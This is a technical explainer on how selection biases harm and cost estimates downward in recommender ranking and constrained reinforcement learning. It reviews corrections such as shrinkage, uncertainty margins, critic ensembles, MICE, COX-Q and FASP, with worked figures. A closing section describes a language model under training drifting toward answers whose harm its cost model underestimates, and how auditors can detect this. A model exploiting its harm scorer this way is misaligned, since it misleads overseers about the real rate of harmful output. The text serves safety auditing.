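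In the earlier example of two posts with true harms of 0.5 and 0.3, Model A's estimate for the chosen post averages 0.25, which is 0.10 too low. Model B's estimate for the same post averages 0.35, which is correct. The system still picks the more harmful post one time in four, because it doesn't use B's estimates to choose.

The team could instead rank by the average of the two models. Wrong picks then fall from 25% to 19%, and the average true harm of the chosen post falls from 0.35 to about 0.34. But the averaged estimate is 0.05 too low for the chosen post, and the team has no independent model left to correct it. In the base case with λ = 1, averaging two independent models reduces the underestimate among selected items from 1.54 to 0.84. It also lowers their true harm from 1.54 below average to 1.69 below.

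It is hard to make the two models' errors independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, model B underestimates the harm of A's selections by 0.6 × 1.54, or 0.92, in the base case. Two models trained on user reports will both miss harms that people don't report, so B should learn from a different kind of evidence where possible, such as expert labels. B also loses its independence if the team adjusts the harm weight until B's forecast looks good.

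Fan and colleagues rejected a second model for advertising because running both on every request would double the computation needed for serving. That objection is weaker for a harm forecast, since B has to score only a sample of the posts that A selects. Ranking by the average of A and B, however, requires running both on every candidate.

Statistical corrections can also improve the forecast without a second model. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) introduces the "zoom correction", which produces valid confidence intervals for the true value of the winner or of the top k options. The correction shrinks as the winner's lead grows. Berman and colleagues also tested bootstrap corrections, which resample the data many times, repeat the choice on each resample, and measure how much the winner's value is inflated. Some versions overcorrected, and the results depended on settings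 that are hard to choose in advance. All these methods leave the original choice in place, even if it was a poor one.

### Selecting less strictly

A system can reduce the underestimate of harm by choosing items at random from the top 10% of the ranking instead of showing only the top 1%. The selection intensity i falls from 2.67 to 1.75. In the base case with λ = 1, the underestimate falls from 1.54 to 1.01.

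When errors are normally distributed, reducing the forecast error by a third this way also reduces the benefits of ranking by a third. True harm goes from 1.54 below average to 1.01 below, and engagement from 1.54 above average to 1.01 above, so engagement minus true harm drops from 3.08 to 2.03. Shrinkage can correct the same forecast without this loss.

Weaker selection makes more sense when a few severe misses dominate at the top of the ranking. In the earlier example of a detector that missed one severe post in ten, showing the top 1% of posts gave a better balance of engagement and harm than the top 0.01% or the top 10%. The right level depends on how often severe misses occur, and the team can find it only by labelling items at several levels of selection.

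### Moving only as far as the evidence allows

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, use random choice in a more targeted way. Their method searches for a policy whose improvement will hold up on held-out data. It weighs the predicted improvement against the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error.

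The test reweights past outcomes to resemble what the new policy would have produced. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the new one always chooses it, each past outcome of that action counts ten times. As the new policy moves further from the old one, these weights grow and the result becomes noisier. The method therefore changes the probability of an action most where the predicted benefit is large and precisely measured.

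Suppose the old policy treats each of two people with probability 0.5. The treatment would help both equally, but the second person's outcomes have half the standard deviation of the first's. Under the paper's formulas, the policy with the highest expected z-score (2.24) treats the second person with certainty and the first with probability 0.625. A policy that maximised the predicted benefit would treat both with certainty, and its expected z-score would be 1.79.

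Bastani and colleagues tested the method on data from a trial of 22 text messages that encouraged about 680,000 pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine. They trained a model on 474,667 patients and tested the policies on another 203,429. The model predicted that giving each patient the message with the best forecast would raise vaccinations by 20%. On the held-out patients, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. A policy from the new method had about the same estimated increase, but this one was significant at the 95% level. That policy gave a fixed message to 47% of patients and chose at random among two or more for the rest. A more cautious policy reached 99% confidence with about half the improvement.

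The method's own forecasts were still far too optimistic, so the team still needed the held-out test. The estimated improvement was about the same as for the simple rule, but it was more certain. In a simulation of refugee placement where no policy could improve employment, the method correctly found no significant improvement.

For a ranker, the outcome could be engagement minus weighted harm, with harm measured by labels or reports. The method would then change the chance of showing a post mainly where the evidence for a benefit is strong. This is again an inference from other settings, and the method requires a platform that already randomises part of its feed. Rare harms would make the measured outcomes very noisy, so the method might change hardly anything.

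### Choosing among the corrections

A team can combine several of these corrections. For example, it could rank by estimates shrunk separately for each group, add a margin only where a hard limit applies, and use an independent model to forecast the feed's harm.

| Correction | Effect on the forecast | Effect on the choice of items | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage by the same fraction | Corrects it if σ is accurate | Keeps the order by harm, but can change the order once engagement counts | A second training run | Misses errors that both versions share |
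| Shrinkage by group | Corrects it within each group | Improves it when some estimates are noisier than others | Enough data to estimate each group's mean and spreads | Uses a wrong mean or spread for a group |
| Uncertainty margin | Usually makes it too high across the catalogue | Favours items that the model knows well | Less exposure for new authors and poorly covered languages | Adds nothing when the model is confidently wrong |
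| Second model as a check | Corrects it if the errors are independent | None | Training a second model and running it on a sample of shown items | Both models miss the same harms |
| Average of two models | Reduces the underestimate | Improves it | Running both models on every candidate | Both models miss the same harms |
| Weaker selection | Reduces the underestimate | Worsens it with normal errors, but can improve it when severe misses dominate | Lower engagement | Leaves part of the underestimate in place |
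| Inference-aware optimisation | Leaves it too optimistic | Favours changes that a held-out test can confirm | A randomised feed and measured outcomes | Finds little to change when outcomes are very noisy |

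## Training by reinforcement learning with an estimated cost

In the systems described so far, people choose the harm weight λ, and the system estimates each item's harm once before ranking it. Some systems trained by reinforcement learning instead estimate the harm that follows over many later steps, learn partly from their own earlier estimates, and adjust λ according to the estimated harm. Selection still favours underestimates in these systems, and training can make the underestimates larger.

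### How training enforces a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. For a video recommender, the state could be what a viewer has watched so far, the action could be showing the next video, and the reward could be the time the viewer spends on it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost to each step, such as harm to the viewer, and sets a limit d on the expected total cost. The aim of training is to find the policy that earns the most reward without exceeding the limit.

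Later steps usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its size. The agent can't observe future totals when it acts, so it relies on a learned reward critic, Q̂_r, to predict an action's total future reward and a learned cost critic, Q̂_c, to predict its total future cost.

A common method trains the policy to maximise

Q̂_r − λ(Q̂_c − d)

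Since λd is the same for every action, it doesn't affect the choice between them. This is the score e − λĥ, with long-run totals in place of one item's engagement and harm. Training alternates between improving the policy on this score and updating the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (Q̂_c − d))

Here Q̂_c is the average over a sample of states. With a limit of 22, a current λ of 2 and a step size of 0.1, an estimated cost of 25 raises λ to 2.3, and an estimated cost of 20 lowers it to 1.8. Researchers call this the primal-dual or Lagrangian method. If the estimates are right, λ should settle near the value that just keeps the policy within the limit.

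### Why the chosen action's cost estimate is too low

As in the first example with two posts, picking the lowest of several noisy estimates favours one that is too low. If the cost critic's errors average zero for every action, then

average of the lowest estimate ≤ lowest true cost

Thrun and Schwartz published the equivalent result for rewards in 1993, and research on cost critics builds on it. If the agent minimises only cost, the inequality is enough to imply an underestimate, because the true cost of the action it picks can't be below the lowest true cost of any available action.

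Usually, though, the agent weighs cost against reward. When λ is zero, errors in the cost estimates don't affect its choices, so selection doesn't favour underestimates. When λ is positive, Ben-Haim's proof still gives the direction of the bias, provided the cost errors average zero whatever the reward estimates are. The one-step formula gives the size of the bias when the errors are normally distributed.

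That proviso can fail if the two critics make related mistakes. Suppose their errors have correlation r, with spread σ_r for reward and σ for cost. If r is positive, choosing actions with overestimated rewards also favours actions with overestimated costs. The chosen actions' estimated costs will be too high on average if rσ_r is greater than λσ. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, this happens at any λ below 0.5. Critics that share part of a neural network could well have errors of this kind, so an auditor should measure the direction of the bias instead of assuming it.

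*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the argument to agents that improve their policy in small steps. The paper compares two updates of the same policy. One reduces the true cost and produces a "true-cost policy", which nobody can compute in practice. The other reduces the critic's estimate of the cost and produces an "estimated-cost policy". The paper concludes that the critic underestimates the cost of the estimated-cost policy, assuming that noise has already made the critic's estimate too low for the true-cost policy.

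Taken literally, that condition assumes part of the conclusion. Noise that averages zero gives no reason to expect a downward bias before the policy has responded to it. The argument doesn't need the bias, however. If the critic is right on average for the true-cost policy, then for small enough steps and on average,

estimated cost of the estimated-cost policy ≤ estimated cost of the true-cost policy

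estimated cost of the true-cost policy = true cost of the true-cost policy

true cost of the true-cost policy ≤ true cost of the estimated-cost policy

The two inequalities hold because each policy does best on the measure it was optimized for. Together, the three lines show that an unbiased critic either underestimates the cost of the policy trained on it or gets it right. A critic whose estimates start out too high might still overestimate that cost. The argument covers only updates that aim purely to reduce cost, which Gao and colleagues assume happen when the agent exceeds its limit.

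### How underestimates spread to earlier states

A cost critic rarely waits to see the whole future before it learns. After each step, training moves its estimate toward

cost of this step + γ × estimated cost from the next state onward

If the estimate for the next state is too low, the target for the current state is too low as well. The current state's estimate then becomes part of the target for the state before it.

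For example, suppose every state offers two actions with equal true costs, and the critic's estimate for each action is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The lower of the two estimates is then 0.05 too low on average, as in the first example with two posts. If the same noise occurs at every later state, the underestimates add up as follows with γ = 0.99.

| Later choices that affect the target | Average underestimate in the target |
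|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 3.14 |
| No end | 4.95 |

Over a long horizon, an error of 0.05 per choice can therefore become one about a hundred times larger. This example is a bad case because the agent always picks the lower cost estimate and the noise never shrinks. An agent that keeps collecting data can correct some of its errors, because it tends to take the actions whose costs it underestimates and then observes their real costs.

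### How underestimates lower the penalty weight

Suppose the policy's true cost is 25, the critic's estimate is 20 and the limit is 22. The policy exceeds the limit by 3, but the estimate is 2 below it, so the update lowers λ when it should raise it. Training then gives more weight to reward, and the policy chooses higher-cost actions.

The weight λ stops changing when the *estimated* cost equals the limit. If λ is still positive then, the true cost exceeds the limit by the amount of the underestimate. Reward estimates need less accuracy. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that they can be far from the truth and still help as long as they put the actions in the right order, whereas the weight update compares the cost estimate with a fixed number.

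The same thing would happen in a ranker that tunes its own harm weight. In the base case used earlier, engagement, harm and error all have a spread of 1, and the system shows the top 1% of items. Suppose the average candidate has a harm of 5 and the ranker adjusts λ until the harm per item shown is 3.5.

| Measure of harm used to adjust λ | Final λ | Estimated harm | True harm | Engagement above average |
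|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranker's estimate | 0.31 | 3.50 | 4.25 | 2.45 |
| Labelled true harm | 0.93 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 1.62 |

If the ranker adjusts the harm weight λ using its own harm estimates, λ settles at a third of the value needed, and harm exceeds the limit by 0.75 per item. Adjusting λ using labelled harm would meet the limit without a better harm model, although engagement would fall. The labels have to come from the items shown, and a delay in labelling could make λ overshoot.

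On-policy reinforcement learning methods learn only from data that the current policy has just collected, so they can compare measured costs with the cost limit. Off-policy methods need less new data because they also learn from actions that earlier policies took. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) explain in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that off-policy methods apply the limit to the critic's cost estimates instead of measured costs.

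This requires converting a limit on one run's total cost into a limit on a discounted estimate. In their navigation tasks, a limit of 10 over 400 steps becomes a limit of about 1.0 on the critic's output. If costs are spread evenly over the run, a critic that underestimates by 0.2 would allow a total cost of about 12.

### Adding a margin to the cost critic

Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained SAC-Lag, an off-policy method with an adjustable penalty weight, on two simulated control tasks. They periodically ran the current policy for 100 episodes (complete runs of the task) and averaged the discounted costs. The critic's estimates were far below these averages, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit.

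Their correction trains several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights, and uses

average of the critics' estimates + c × their standard deviation

This is the same kind of uncertainty margin used in ranking. For example, if four critics give 18, 20, 22 and 24, their average is 21 and their standard deviation is 2.24. With a limit of 22, the average alone would lower λ. Adding a margin with c = 0.5 gives 22.1, which raises λ slightly, and c = 2 gives 25.5.

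Wu and colleagues use the higher figure when they update the policy and λ. Each critic still learns from its own uncorrected estimate of the next state, so the margin doesn't directly stop low estimates from spreading to earlier states. The margin does steer the policy away from actions on which the critics disagree. Errors that all the critics share remain, as they do when a team retrains a harm model on the same data.

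A large margin can also rule out good policies that really are within the limit. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that keeps training steady near the limit. In effect, it replaces λ with

max(0, λ + κ × (estimated cost including the margin − d))

where κ sets the strength of the adjustment. With λ = 5, κ = 10 and a limit of 22, an estimate of 22.1 increases the working weight to 6 at once, and an estimate of 21.8 reduces it to 3. The policy swings less from one side of the limit to the other, so it collects more data on similar behaviour. The critics then agree more closely and the margin shrinks.

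The complete method, CAL, used four to six cost critics and a margin of 0.5 standard deviations on almost every task. In some tasks, robots had to press the right button without hitting obstacles. In others, simulated walkers had to obey a speed limit. CAL earned more reward from small amounts of data than the other off-policy methods. It eventually matched the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples and violations, although one of those methods earned more on several navigation tasks.

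Removing the margin caused many more violations, and on two navigation tasks the policy never learned to stay within the limit. Removing the steadying penalty caused large swings in both reward and cost. Setting either too high reduced reward or slowed its growth. These results suggest that the margin was necessary on some tasks. On one button-pressing task, however, the critics didn't overestimate cost early in training even with the margin. This exception matters for rare harms because Wu and colleagues attribute it to costs that occurred so seldom that the critics had trouble learning them.

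### A test in advertising

Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a real advertising platform. The policy set bids for 47,244 advertisers to maximise their payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. The platform recorded 204.8 million bids over four weeks. The policy could change only once a week, so a mistake could persist for days. Advertisers switched between policies during the test to make the comparison fairer.

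| Method | Payments, week 3 | Violations, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Violations, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |

Payments are in normalised units. CAL collected more than twice as much as any of the four alternatives in both weeks and broke fewer of the return targets, so here caution didn't reduce reward relative to the other methods. But a violation rate above 17% is still high for a constraint, and CAL's payments fell from 656 in the first week to 226 in the fourth.

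The experiment shows that the method can work at scale, but it didn't compare the cost critic's estimates with the actual outcomes, so it doesn't show that the method worked because it corrected an underestimate. CAL differs from the alternatives in several other ways. On the simulated tasks, for instance, it updated its networks up to 40 times for each new observation.

### Remembering unsafe states

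Gao and colleagues looked for the same underestimate in two on-policy methods, PID Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). PID Lagrangian sets λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is growing. At each update, CPO looks for the largest improvement in reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and changes the policy only slightly.

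Gao and colleagues took the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes as the true value. Both methods' critics consistently underestimated this value throughout training in several environments. The problem is therefore not confined to off-policy methods or to those with an ordinary penalty weight. The gaps are plotted as curves, without average sizes.

Their correction, MICE, raises the training targets themselves. It stores states in which the agent recently incurred a cost, then adds an extra cost to new states that resemble them. For each new state, MICE finds the ten most similar stored states and calculates

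extra cost = √(sum of 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001))

If all ten are identical to the new state, the extra cost is 3.16 before rescaling. It falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and to 0.10 at a distance of 1. The correction therefore acts mainly close to known danger, whereas Wu and colleagues' margin acts wherever the critics disagree.

A multiplier controls how much of this extra cost enters the target. It rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost observed in recent runs and falls when the estimate is above that cost. It also shrinks as training continues, so that the estimates can converge to the true cost.

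Gao and colleagues tested MICE mainly on eight simulated tasks, with six random starts for each method. Their curves show fewer violations than the alternatives, with similar or better reward, and no violations on the four speed-limited walking tasks. The gap between estimated and true cost shrank to nearly zero. They also tried using the higher of two cost critics' estimates, which reduced the underestimate but did not remove it.

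The benefit of MICE seems to depend on where it adds the extra cost, not just on tightening the limit. Adding a cost to the constraint leaves less room for real costs, which would reduce violations even if the original estimates were right. A further test provides some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and a cost of 5 led to more violations than a cost of 3.

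The theoretical guarantees support the method less strongly than the experiments do. The proof of convergence assumes a finite number of states, a separate table entry for each action in each state, and unlimited visits to all of them. Ordinary cost estimates also converge under these conditions, so the proof doesn't show that the memory helps. A second result gives a worst-case bound on how far one update can push the cost over its limit. With the discount factor and step limit used in the experiments, the excess can be up to 1,400 times the policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state, minus the total extra cost. Even an advantage of 0.1 would allow an excess of 140 before that subtraction, while the cost limit in the experiments was 25.

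MICE also depends on knowing which states were unsafe. The simulators returned every cost without error, but Gao and colleagues warn that real costs may be noisy. They suggest storing states whose expected total cost exceeds a threshold, so that a single wrong reading would matter less. But if that expected cost comes from the same critic, the states whose costs it underestimates most would be the least likely to enter the memory.

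### When costs are rare

Li and colleagues proposed COX-Q, another off-policy method, in March 2026. Its cost critics predict a range of possible totals instead of a single average. The method can pool these predictions and drop the lowest ones before averaging. For example, if ten predictions are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10, dropping the lowest two raises the average from 3.0 to 3.75.

COX-Q also restricts the agent's exploration as the estimated cost approaches the limit. This helped on the speed-limited walking tasks but made little difference in navigation, where costs were rare. Early in navigation training, the cost estimates were too low and the policies exceeded the cost limit. The restriction on exploration depends on these estimates, so it can't do much when they are wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, more than the way the agent explores, is the main bottleneck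 when costs are rare.

COX-Q's estimates did approach the true costs later in training, and its navigation rewards matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods. For these tasks it kept all the pooled predictions and instead used the average of the worse outcomes, because dropping too many predictions could slow learning when rewards and costs are rare. Li and colleagues also reduced CAL to one update per observation, because frequent updates made it too cautious when costs were either 0 or 1. The settings that worked for Wu and colleagues may therefore not suit rare harms.

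A driving simulation shows a possible downside of caution. Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with CAL and a version of ORAC, another cautious method that explores more freely. They trained each method once per scenario and tested it on 2,000 runs. In the table, unsafe runs are those with a collision, a departure from the road or a serious rule violation.

| Scenario | Method | Unsafe test runs | Runs that timed out | Unsafe events in training |
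|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 193 | 1 | 1,544 |
| Overtaking | ORAC version | 100 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 103 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 24 | 1 | 739 |
| Intersection | ORAC version | 19 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 14 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |
| T-junction | ORAC version | 33 | 86 | 3,837 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

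In the overtaking scenario, the ORAC version had about as few unsafe runs as COX-Q, but it failed to finish 44% of its runs in time, a problem COX-Q avoided. COX-Q's final policy was safer than CAL's, but COX-Q had more unsafe events than CAL during training in every scenario.

None of these policies met the cost limit in the tests. Each unsafe event added a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01 per run, which allows one event in 1,000 runs. COX-Q had one in about 19 runs when overtaking and one in about 143 at the intersection. Li and colleagues set the limit close to zero to keep the agent under pressure to reduce risk, but the policies exceeded it by enough to show that a formal limit guarantees little. Each method was trained only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

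### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on existing records. If the policy favours an action because the action's estimated cost is too low, no new data arrive to correct the estimate before deployment. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called FASP, which makes both critics' estimates more pessimistic for actions that look unsafe or unfamiliar.

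FASP first scores each recorded action by the worst cost that follows within a fixed number of steps, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and labels actions that score above 0.5 as unsafe. If the window is long enough, an action followed by a cost of 1 is labeled unsafe when that cost occurs up to 13 steps later (a score of 0.51), but not 14 steps later (0.49). The critic is therefore trained on labels that mark actions as unsafe before the harm occurs.

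A second model learns to generate combinations of states and actions like those in the records. FASP keeps the generated examples that a classifier marks as unsafe, along with some that lie outside the range of the data. It then trains the cost critic to give these examples a high average cost, and the reward critic to give them a low average reward.

Lowering the reward estimate guards against an action whose apparent reward is large enough to outweigh even a raised cost. Tao and colleagues report that FASP earns competitive rewards on standard offline tasks and has its clearest advantage in safety. But FASP penalises an unfamiliar action twice, even if the action is safe and valuable. In a recommender, this would add to the disadvantage that uncertainty margins create for new authors and poorly covered languages.

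The proof that FASP raises the cost estimates enough also has a gap. It assumes that every combination of state and action had some chance of appearing in the original records. It therefore does not cover combinations that had no chance of appearing, which need the extra caution most.

### Language models with a cost model

A developer could apply a cost limit to a language model by training it with two learned scores for each complete answer, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Gao and colleagues name language models as a possible use of their method, although all their experiments use simulated robots.

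If training treats the whole answer as one action, the target includes no later estimates, so errors don't spread backwards from step to step. They can still lower the penalty weight, λ. Suppose the developer allows 1% of answers to be harmful and adjusts λ using the cost model's estimates. Training may settle at an estimated rate of 1% when independent judges would find 1.5%. The policy has learned to give answers whose harm the cost model underestimates, and λ is too low to bring the true rate down to 1%.

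To detect this, the developer could have independent judges label random samples of answers from before and after training, using the same prompts. If the cost model's estimates match the judges' labels before training but fall below them afterwards, training has moved the language model toward answers whose cost the model underestimates. The judges need evidence that the cost model lacks, or both may miss the same harms.

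### How far the results carry over to recommenders

A recommender that ranks each screen separately with a fixed penalty weight λ has only the one-step underestimate of harm. Errors can spread to earlier states if the recommender learns the long-run effects of its choices from its own estimates, and they can lower λ if it adjusts λ using estimated harm. A system can have either feature without the other, so an auditor should check for each separately.

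The direction of the effect should carry over to ranking systems better than its size. Wu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all found underestimates of cost in simulated control tasks, using different methods. But in a simulator, one policy can be run hundreds of times and every cost measured exactly. Harm to real viewers is harder to measure. If a harm occurs in one viewing session in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sessions would contain no cases 37% of the time, even with perfect labels.

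The advertising test involved real people on a real platform, but its constraint concerned sales revenue, which the platform recorded automatically. Harm to viewers may go unreported or appear only much later. A corrected cost critic would still underestimate any harm missing from its training data.

An auditor can adapt the episode test by choosing random sessions, recording the cost critic's estimate at the start of each, and labelling the harm that follows. The auditor needs to discount the labelled costs at the same rate as the estimate and cover a long enough period. With γ = 0.99 and a constant harm per step, the first 100 steps contain only 63% of the discounted total the critic should predict, so an auditor who stopped there would find no error in an estimate that was 37% too low.
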